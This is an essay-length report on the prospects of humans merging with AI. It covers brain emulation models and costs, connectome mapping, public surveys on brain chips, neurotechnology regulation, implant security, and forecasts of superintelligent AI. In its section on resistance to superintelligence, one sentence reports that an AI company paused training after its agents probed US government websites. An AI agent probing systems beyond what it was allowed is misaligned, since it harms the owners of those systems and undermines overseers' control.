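The most advanced worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It has 136 detailed neurons, which move a simulated body with 96 muscles and respond to what the body senses. The simulated worm zigzags toward a chemical as a real one does, but the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and all its other behaviors. It also does not represent any particular worm. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms, so a generic model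 would be a poor copy of an individual even in an animal this simple.

For the fruit fly, Shiu and colleagues built a model in 2024 from a real connectome, with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. That is about 91 percent of the brain's neurons. They treated each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, and they adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is impressive for such simple neurons, but the model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it cannot learn. (Philip Shiu is also an author of the report that describes this result.)

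Other researchers have made virtual flies that walk and fly through simulated landscapes, but they control those bodies with ordinary artificial neural networks rather than with the model of a fly's brain, which does not have a body.

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, which makes its brain unusually easy to film. In 2024 Liu and colleagues used recordings from such fish to build a model that used sight to hold its position in moving water, and they tested it in a swimming robot. Each unit in the model stood for the average activity of many neurons, so it reproduced the behavior without copying the brain. Another team filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and trained an AI to predict the neurons' subsequent activity. Its predictions were best over short periods, and training on two other fish did not improve them. Researchers are also mapping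 the connectome, or neural wiring, of the fish they filmed, which should let them test how well wiring predicts activity in the same animal.

Computer models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modeled a column of the visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The model reproduced average firing rates and how different types of neuron respond to moving stripes. A later study found that the model's electrical currents did not match those in real mice, and improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. The original model had therefore produced some of the right outputs through the wrong mechanisms, which an emulation is supposed to avoid.

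A program can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has without being a copy of one. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI scans cannot show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 the speed of a real brain.

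### Why data is the main obstacle

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report's materials, concludes that the field mainly lacks experimental data. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough for a worm. If hardware were the main obstacle, someone would have emulated the worm decades ago.

No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's. Most use a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, and they capture only one to 30 images a second, too few to catch every spike.

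The best method for mice records about a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million readings a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second, 7,000 times as many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, whole-brain recording would become possible in about 55 years for a mouse and a century for a human.

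Even that forecast may be too optimistic, because light scatters in brain tissue. Microscopes can resolve single cells only about 1 to 1.5 millimeters into a mouse's brain, and recording human neurons this way would require genetically modifying them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals whose neurons researchers can both record and map. They would use the data to learn to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then apply those predictions to mammals. Human emulation depends on this step, which they call an unsolved problem.

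Researchers cannot work out a brain's synapse strengths and cell properties from recordings alone, however many they make, because different combinations can produce the same activity. They also need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes. They can do this with light in genetically modified animals, but not with single neurons in a living human brain.

### Computing needs and the price of a connectome

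Data may be the main obstacle, but a human emulation would also need a large computer. The table's computing and memory figures for the fly and the human are scaled from the report's estimates per mouse neuron. They cover simple to moderately detailed neuron models running at normal speed. The higher connectome costs assume about $100 per neuron, as in recent zebrafish projects, and the lower ones assume $1, which the summary's trend line approaches by 2030.

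| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Memory to run the model | 2 to 4 gigabytes | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes |
| Operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Raw images at 10 nanometers | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |
| Connectome at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
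| Connectome at $1 per neuron | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Whole emulation project | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | $1 billion or more | $10 billion or more |

Schons estimates that simple models of the brain would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. The chips would spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating, so faster processors would not help much. Still, companies already run data centers with far more than 20,000 GPUs.

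The summary's chart of falling costs also marks budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, which imply prices of about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. Both budgets would be far too small at the recent price of $100 per neuron. The $10 billion human project in the last row of the table is hard to reconcile with these thresholds, because it would allow only 12 cents per neuron even if all the money went to the map. The project would have to cost much more, or prices would first have to fall well below $1.

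Most of the uncertainty comes from proofreading. Software traces each neuron through millions of images, and people correct it where it has joined two neurons or cut one in half. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, while proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

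Schons now thinks that a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million. He gives three reasons:

- Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can trace its connections.
- Protein barcodes from the nonprofit E11 Bio give neurons distinct colors, which makes it easier to match up broken pieces.
- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, makes proofreading much faster.

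The estimate extrapolates a long way from these advances. E11 Bio tested its barcodes on about 0.01 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, roughly 1/46,000 of the whole. At the speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic micrometers an hour, a mouse brain would take nearly 7 million hours. If people supervised all those hours at $30 an hour, proofreading would cost about $200 million, twice his total estimate. His estimate therefore holds only if the barcodes or better software remove most of the remaining work.

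Mapping a human brain is also harder than one would expect from its neuron count alone. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but around 3,000 times the volume. If costs rose in proportion to volume, a method that mapped a mouse brain for $100 million would cost $300 billion for a human brain.

So far, researchers have imaged about one cubic millimeter of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in enough detail to see synapses. The sample contained about 16,000 cells, and the first release included 104 that people had fully proofread. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron. At that speed, proofreading a whole human brain would take 150 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work counts. Producing a human connectome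 on any plausible budget therefore requires automation.

### How much detail a copy needs

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of a neuron's machinery an emulation must include, and the answer affects both the scan and the computer.

| Level of detail | What the scan must show | Computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron is a single point | Connections, and whether they excite or inhibit | About 300,000 operations per neuron |
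| Each neuron has several compartments | Also the cell's shape and electrical properties | About 4 million operations per neuron |
| Individual molecules | Also the type, number and position of molecules | Perhaps a billion operations per synapse |

The last figure is only an illustration, based on a hypothetical program that tracks 1,000 molecules at each synapse and updates each one a million times a second. For the neocortex's estimated 164 trillion synapses, that would take 1.6 × 10²³ operations a second, about 100 times the combined peak speed of all the computers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

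The fly model is evidence for the simplest level, since it made good predictions with point neurons. But those predictions were mostly about short responses in two well-studied circuits. The effects of drugs suggest that molecules matter more for memory and personality. Within minutes, a sedative can stop someone from forming memories without rewiring their brain. A copy with the right connectome but slightly wrong chemistry might behave as if the person were permanently drugged.

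A computer may not need to track every molecule. Researchers might use detailed simulations of a few synapses to find simpler rules that have the same effects, then use those rules for the whole brain. They could test this with models of worms and flies, adding one feature at a time and checking whether the model's behavior improves.

More detail would also make scanning more expensive. Synapses are visible at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometers, but gap junctions, where two neurons connect directly, are only about 2 nanometers wide. Going from 10 nanometers to 2 would produce 125 times as much image data. Electron microscopes also show very little about which molecules are present. Expansion microscopy can reveal about 20 proteins in the same tissue, but it takes repeated rounds of staining and imaging, and the worm alone has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use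 as signals.

The way a program updates synapses can affect the computation required as much as the level of detail does. A program that updates each of the neocortex's synapses 10,000 times a second, using eight operations each time, needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 40 times the top of the human range in the earlier table. If it instead updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second, and uses 100 operations each time, it needs 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Better programming could therefore reduce the computation by a factor of 800 without leaving out any biology, although storing the synapses would take as much memory as before.

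### Whether copies could arrive in time

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades. If AI becomes superintelligent before then, people who want to copy their brains to keep up with it will start out behind.

A superintelligent AI could help by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but it would still need microscopes. One recent expansion method imaged 0.001 cubic millimeters of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a single microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain. A faster microscope described by Zanichelli and colleagues collects data 56 times as quickly, but not yet at the resolution needed. If engineers could combine the two, about 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At the faster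 model's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $3 billion to $4 billion.

A large government or company could afford that, but the scan would come near the end of the project. Researchers would first want to copy a mouse and check that the copy learned and behaved normally, because a failed human scan would destroy a person's brain without producing a working copy. Even with superhuman AI planning the work, preparing tissue takes days and testing behavior takes months, so going from today's methods to a working human copy within a year looks optimistic.

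The copy might then be too slow and expensive to keep up with AI. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour, and the same chips could run many copies of an AI designed to use them efficiently. Communication delays also limit the copy's speed. If a program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, running it 100 times faster than a biological brain leaves one microsecond for each step. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 meters in that time, so it would be hard to synchronize chips across a large data center.

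These limits may not be final. Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so the chips simulating those parts could exchange messages less often than once per step. Engineers might also train a smaller program to imitate the emulation, perhaps one that needs closer to the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain. But that program would be a simulation in the report's sense, and it might behave less and less like the person over months or years.

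Emulation would also have more time if AI progress stalled or governments held it back long enough for neuroscience to catch up. But the extra time would not make a copied human as capable as a superintelligence. A person who thinks ten times as fast still makes human mistakes and can hold only so much in mind. Matching a superintelligence would require redesigning the copy, which would make it less clear that the original person had survived.

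People who mainly want to live longer have less reason to hurry. Chemically fixed tissue can be stored until microscopes improve, so they could have their brains preserved after death and hope that a later generation will scan them. This would work only if preservation keeps every detail a copy needs, and nobody yet knows what those details are.

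## Whether society would allow it and people would want it

Merging is socially feasible only if people choose it, the law permits it, it is available to more than a rich few, and institutions can keep its users safe. The mildest degree of merging is already widespread, since around a billion people use OpenAI's services through a screen. Persuading healthy people to have brain surgery would be much harder.

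### What people say they want

The most detailed survey of opinion on brain chips is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*, 10,260 American adults answered it in November 2021. Pew asked about a chip that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. Only 20 percent said they would want one, and 78 percent said they would not. Opinions of brain chips depended heavily on the purpose:

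| Purpose of the chip | In favor | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping paralyzed people move | 77 percent | 8 percent | 14 percent |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32 percent | 34 percent | 32 percent |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25 percent | 42 percent | 31 percent |
| Processing information better | 13 percent | 56 percent | 31 percent |

For the last row, Pew asked whether widespread use would be a good or bad idea for society, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those in the other rows. Of these uses, searching the internet by thought is the closest to linking a brain with an AI.

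Better engineering could address some of the objections. Fifty-nine percent said chips would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, and 53 percent said the same of chips that didn't require surgery. Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Kurzweil has joined Subsense, which hopes to avoid surgery by developing an interface made of nanoparticles that people would snort.

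Other objections are moral or religious and would apply even if the chip worked well. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of respondents, and 81 percent of the highly religious, said that using chips to process information better would be meddling with nature and would cross a line. The Heritage Foundation's *A Chip Cannot Renew the Mind* argues on religious grounds that freedom of conscience becomes harder to preserve when a machine mediates the mind.

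*Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports that 20 percent of respondents in a more recent YouGov survey of 17 countries and regions would consider a chip, including 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women. Pew's figure was similar, but considering a chip is less of a commitment than wanting one, so the two surveys don't show that opinion has stayed the same.

*Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026) compares surveys of 1,000 people in Switzerland in 2023 and 1,078 in 2025. Respondents answered questions about wearable devices, implants under the skin and brain-computer interfaces as a single category. The share who had never heard of such technologies fell from 75 to 67 percent, while the share who said they used one rose from 5.1 to 8.9 percent. Frascaria and colleagues conclude that the technologies are spreading from enthusiasts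 to an early majority.

We can learn little about brain implants from that conclusion, because some of the "users" had pacemakers, although the question was about non-medical devices, and others may have had only a wearable. Among people who knew about the technologies but didn't use them, the share who strongly intended to start was 12 percent (24 of 196) in 2023 and 8 percent (21 of 260) in 2025, but these numbers are too small to be sure that interest fell. Agreement with transhumanist ideas also fell, from 2.55 to 2.35 on a five-point scale. But people saw slightly less risk in 2025, so greater awareness did not make them more afraid.

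Even people who approve of medical implants may not get one. According to *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*, use of deep brain stimulation, a treatment for diseases such as Parkinson's, leveled off at 1 to 2 percent of patients despite decades of research. Patients may be even less willing to get brain-computer interfaces, because these also carry a greater risk of hacking.

### Approving a device for healthy people

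The FDA approves a medical device for a stated use in a stated group of patients. FDA guidance (2021) defines implanted brain-computer interfaces as devices that restore lost movement or sensation to patients with paralysis or amputation. If Neuralink's current trial succeeds, the company could seek permission to sell its implant to people like those in the trial. To market it to healthy people, the company would need separate approval, with evidence that the benefits to them outweighed the risks.

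It is hard to show that a brain implant's benefits outweigh its risks for healthy people, because they have less to gain. If one operation in a hundred caused a serious complication, many people with severe paralysis might reasonably accept that risk. But if 100 million healthy people had the operation, a million would suffer serious complications, and many of the 100 million could have got the same benefit from a keyboard. The FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* adds that the risks can vary with the implant's location, its proposed use and who receives it.

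The lack of a medical benefit doesn't rule out approval. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body, and the FDA has approved breast implants for cosmetic use. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* compares brain surgery on healthy people to cosmetic procedures, which people have because they want them. European Union law is stricter about certain products without a medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. These products must pose no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of safety.

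Healthy people might also get implants without a separate approval, because American doctors can generally use an approved device for other purposes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Ambiguities in Neurotech Regulation* warns that doctors could use an implant approved for severe disability to enhance healthy people, without any formal assessment of the risks and benefits. The article responded to a federal court ruling that limited the FDA's power to ban a device for one use while allowing others. Congress gave the agency that power in 2022, so the FDA could now ban the use of implants for enhancement. But a ban takes time, and a few willing surgeons could enhance the first healthy people before one took effect.

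China has some limits of its own, including a general privacy law and 2024 ethics guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces, although it is often presented as the place where limits won't apply. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, says China has no privacy or security rules specifically for neural data to slow it down. That is a rival's assessment, and it doesn't mention the general law or the guidelines. China also promotes the industry. In 2025 seven government departments called for major technical advances by 2027 and internationally competitive companies by 2030. So far this has mainly meant devices for patients, such as Neuracle's implant for spinal cord injuries.

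### Rules on brain data and coercion

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then bought a headset that records brain activity through the scalp and sued its American maker, Emotiv, over its use of his recordings. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete them and held that it needed his specific consent to use them for research, even in anonymous form. The case shows that courts can enforce such protections against a foreign company, but the court did not have to decide whether a healthy person may have a brain implant.

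In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Under it, workers should use neurotechnology only if they opt in, and healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the recommendation also calls for governments to ban direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves. But the recommendation isn't binding (UN News, 2025), so governments decide whether to turn it into law.

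Some US states have acted on neural data before the federal government. CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data* says the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, usually doesn't cover neural data from consumer devices because companies collect it outside medical settings. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have laws on neural data, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). In the first six weeks of 2026, legislators in six states introduced nine more bills. One in Illinois would forbid employers to require neurotechnology as a condition of employment, pay or benefits.

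Most of these rules require consent, so they wouldn't stop a willing adult from merging. But consent becomes harder to withdraw as people grow dependent on a device. Someone can stop using a headset that tracks their concentration and lose very little, while someone whose memory relies on an AI would have to give up part of their memory to stop it from reading their brain.

### Whether competition would make people adopt it

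In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, the technology entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told people to "eat the AI". He argued that most people don't want an implant today but will eventually get one. He predicted that a colleague would get an implant first and that others would hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, before giving in. Center for Genetics and Society (2026) quotes his reason: "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with."

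This could happen even if nobody wanted surgery for its own sake. Suppose two lawyers are competing for a promotion worth $100,000, and implant surgery would cost each of them $20,000, counting the price and the risk. Without implants, each has an even chance of promotion, worth $50,000 on average. If only one gets an implant and her chance rises to 90 percent, her prospects are worth $70,000 after the cost of surgery, while her rival's are worth $10,000. The rival can raise that to $30,000 by getting an implant too. They then have even chances again, but each is $20,000 worse off than if neither had had surgery.

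The argument depends on the implant raising her chance of promotion to 90 percent. Her rival can use the same AI through a screen, so the implant might give her very little advantage. If AI could do most of the legal work by itself, the firm might not need to promote either of them. Competition could therefore push people to use AI without pushing them to get implants.

Smartphone ownership among American adults rose from about 35 percent in 2011 to about 90 percent in 2023, but someone who regretted buying a phone could sell it or stop using it. Cosmetic surgery is a closer comparison to merging with AI because it shows that many healthy people will accept an operation for a social or personal benefit. The International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery estimated that surgeons performed 15.8 million cosmetic operations in 2023, or about one for every 500 people in the world. Elective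 surgery can therefore be a large business without becoming something that nearly everyone has.

Doping in sport is the best evidence for Phoenix's view. Ulrich and colleagues (2018) estimated from an anonymous survey that 44 percent of athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships had doped in the previous year, although drug tests usually catch only 1 or 2 percent. The survey's instructions were complicated, so hurried answers may have inflated the figure. Even so, it suggests that many people will take health risks and break rules when a small advantage decides who wins. Most jobs aren't like a race, because two good nurses can both help their patients. Pressure to get implants would probably be strongest where rewards go to whoever is slightly ahead, as in financial trading or war. NSCEB warns that countries could use brain-computer interfaces to control swarms of drones.

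In Pew's survey, 60 percent thought that most people would feel pressured to get a chip if chips became widespread. In Switzerland, concern about pressure held steady between 2023 and 2025, while most other perceived risks declined. Benjamin (2019), in *Silicon Valley wants to read your mind*, reports that Musk expected users' higher earnings to offset the large loans they would need for surgery. Benjamin fears that people would take on huge debts just to keep their jobs. A law like the Illinois bill could stop an employer from demanding an implant, but not from promoting whoever produced the most.

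### Who could afford it and who would control it

In Pew's survey, 57 percent thought brain chips would widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans, and 10 percent thought they would narrow it. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) also lists inequality among the main problems. If an implant made people think better, early users could earn more and spend the money on the next upgrade. They could also pass the advantage on to their children. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can make them more intelligent.

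Transhumanists reply that new technologies start out expensive and then get cheaper. Kurzweil often points to mobile phones. Early ones worked badly and only the rich could afford them, but billions of people now own one. If an implant cost $100,000 and its price halved every two years, it would cost about $3,000 after ten years.

But surgery probably won't get cheaper as quickly as electronics. If a $50,000 implant operation included $10,000 of hardware, making the hardware free would still leave a bill of $40,000. Neuralink's surgical robot could reduce that remaining cost, and a method without surgery might avoid much of it. Even a ten-year wait for lower prices could be too long for someone who wanted an implant to keep up with AI, or with colleagues who already had one.

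Lower prices also wouldn't give users control over the device. Billions of people can afford phones, but two companies control the operating systems on almost all of them. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in a Norwegian medical journal, cites a 2024 survey in which 29 of 30 neurotechnology companies set no limit on the type or amount of neural data they could collect. *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, argues that Neuralink has repeatedly avoided oversight. The Heritage Foundation is conservative, so opposition to brain chips could unite people who agree on little else.

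Americans disagree, however, about how much the government should regulate brain chips. In Pew's survey, 64 percent of Democrats worried more that it would go too easy, while 62 percent of Republicans worried more that it would go too far. Strict rules might even help the industry. *FDA and Future of Brain-Computer Interface* (2007) suggested that, without competent regulation from the start, a public backlash might keep enhancement technologies from being fully developed.

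### Hacking and abandoned implants

Any implant that connects to a computer gives attackers a possible way in. Researchers have already found such weaknesses in other implants. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker within radio range could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way.

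The danger depends on what the implant can do. The Heritage Foundation quotes a cybersecurity expert who says that hackers could theoretically gain access to patients' thoughts and memories. Today's implants can't read memories that way, so an attacker would be more likely to steal recordings of neural activity or disrupt a paralyzed person's control of a cursor. A two-way link would be far more dangerous, because whoever controlled it might be able to create false sensations or make a choice feel more attractive. A company could also do this to sell products, and the user might never notice.

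Cooley's *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026) describes device makers starting to apply lessons from earlier connected devices. In guidance issued in 2025, the FDA expects makers to list the software components in their devices and to be able to fix flaws throughout a device's life. This protects users only while someone continues to write the fixes.

People with implants can lose support when the manufacturer runs short of money. Second Sight, the American company that made the Argus II retinal implant, stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020 as its money ran short. More than 350 people around the world had received one of its retinal implants. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that users had been left with obsolete technology in their eyes. They could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts, and removing the implant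 would have meant more surgery.

The Argus II reached the American market through a special route for devices that treat rare conditions. This route gives patients devices that companies might otherwise not develop, but it leaves few customers to pay for long-term support. Enhancement implants could have a much larger market, though a large company can also drop a product that loses money. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* reports the same concern about trial participants, who may depend on an unsupported device once the research ends.

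Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to feel that it was part of her (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023). When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried to keep it, but doctors removed it and she grieved for it. Her implant only warned of seizures, whereas someone who had merged with an AI could lose memories and abilities they used all day if the company switched off the AI or raised its price, even if the electronics still worked.

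Governments could require implant makers to set aside money for future repairs and removals, use standard parts that other companies could service, and release their software and designs if they closed. These measures would make implants more expensive, but they would protect people from losing part of themselves if a maker went bankrupt.

### Resistance to building superintelligent AI

Society could also block merging by refusing to allow superintelligent AI. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions may have affected the answers.

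In 2026 some AI companies joined the calls for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks over the summer. In September it paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop when their own systems alarm them, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

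Governments have asked for less. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A temporary slowdown in AI development would help people who want to merge, because implants are developing much more slowly than AI. A permanent ban on superintelligence would remove the need to keep up with it, though people might still want implants for other reasons.

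Companies find local opposition to data centers harder to ignore, because they need land, power and permits to build. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents helped block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that they helped delay. Residents objected more to noise, water use and higher electricity bills than to superintelligence. The $64 billion total is less than a tenth of what large technology companies expected to invest in 2026, and a company that loses a permit in one county can apply in another.

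## Research effort, money and time

Kurzweil expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029 and people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. The two dates depend on different kinds of work. An AI company can train a new model in months and release it to millions of users at once, but a brain implant company has to operate on people one at a time and then wait to see how they fare.

### When forecasters expect superintelligent AI

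The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts some of the earliest arrival dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much.

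The AI Futures Project had expected these milestones later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

In August the AI Futures Project described a simple way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain equal to 1 times their unaided speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and would reach 19 times, a twentyfold speed-up, when the automated coder arrived. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date to late 2027.

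METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November revision. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods of estimating when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

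Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. At the bottom of METR's plausible range, AI would provide a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people slowed AI down.

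Other forecasters expect to wait much longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes that it happens this century, their answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by then.

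One community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus puts the median arrival date of the first general AI system at November 2030, with a 50 percent chance that it arrives between March 2028 and October 2036. The median has not moved steadily in one direction. It was July 2032 in August 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

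| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car | Median of November 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median of 2047 |
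| Forecasting Research Institute | AI for sale that beats 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Expert median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions don't explain the gap between the first and last rows. The panel expects AGI more than 20 years later, even though its AGI only has to beat most professionals, while the AI in the first row has to beat the best experts.

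The panel has already been too cautious on one short-term question. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. The AI Impacts survey is older still, and its answers depended heavily on wording. The median date for automating every task was 2047, but for automating every occupation it was 2116. These are reasons to give more weight to recent forecasts that predict earlier dates, though a forecast that moves by years after one report could move back after another.

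### How long earlier implants took

Cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation are the most successful devices that send signals into the nervous system. The surgeon William House began implanting cochlear devices in Los Angeles in 1961, and the FDA approved one in 1984. Alim-Louis Benabid's team in Grenoble began using deep brain stimulation for tremor in 1987, and the FDA approved it in 1997.

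| Device | First human use | First US approval | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 1961 | 1984 | About 1 million implants by 2022 |
| Deep brain stimulation | 1987 | 1997 | More than 160,000 people by 2019 |
| BrainGate and later BCIs | 2004 | None for long-term use by November 2026 | Probably a few hundred people |

Surgeons have fitted a million cochlear implants in 61 years, but the World Health Organization estimates that more than 430 million people need help with disabling hearing loss. Many of them would do well with a hearing aid or could not benefit from an implant. Even so, a safe and effective device can be available for decades and still reach only a small share of the people with the condition it treats.

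These examples may make implant development look faster than it is, since both devices succeeded. The Argus II also reached the market, but its maker later abandoned it. On the other hand, China approved the NEO implant less than three years after its first human use in October 2023, so regulators can move quickly when a device is simple and patients need it.

### A schedule for a brain implant

Neuralink now has permission for a pivotal trial. The table shows how long it might take to get from there to an implant approved for healthy people. The length of every step is an assumption, and the totals are calculated from those assumptions.

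| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit patients and operate on them | 1 year | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Follow the last patient | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| FDA review | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Wider medical use | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Trials in healthy people | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Second FDA review | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| **Total** | **6.5 years** | **13.5 years** | **25 years** |
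| **Finish, starting in January 2027** | **Mid-2033** | **Mid-2040** | **Early 2052** |

Wider medical use takes years because rare harms show up only in large groups. Doctors must follow about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 1,000. Neuralink has a little over 30 participants. If that number doubled every year, it would take nearly seven years to reach 3,000.

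A company could save time by starting trials in healthy people before it had finished studying patients. But the schedule covers only an implant that turns brain signals into commands. Someone who had one in 2040 could operate a computer without using their hands, but would still have to read what an AI wrote.

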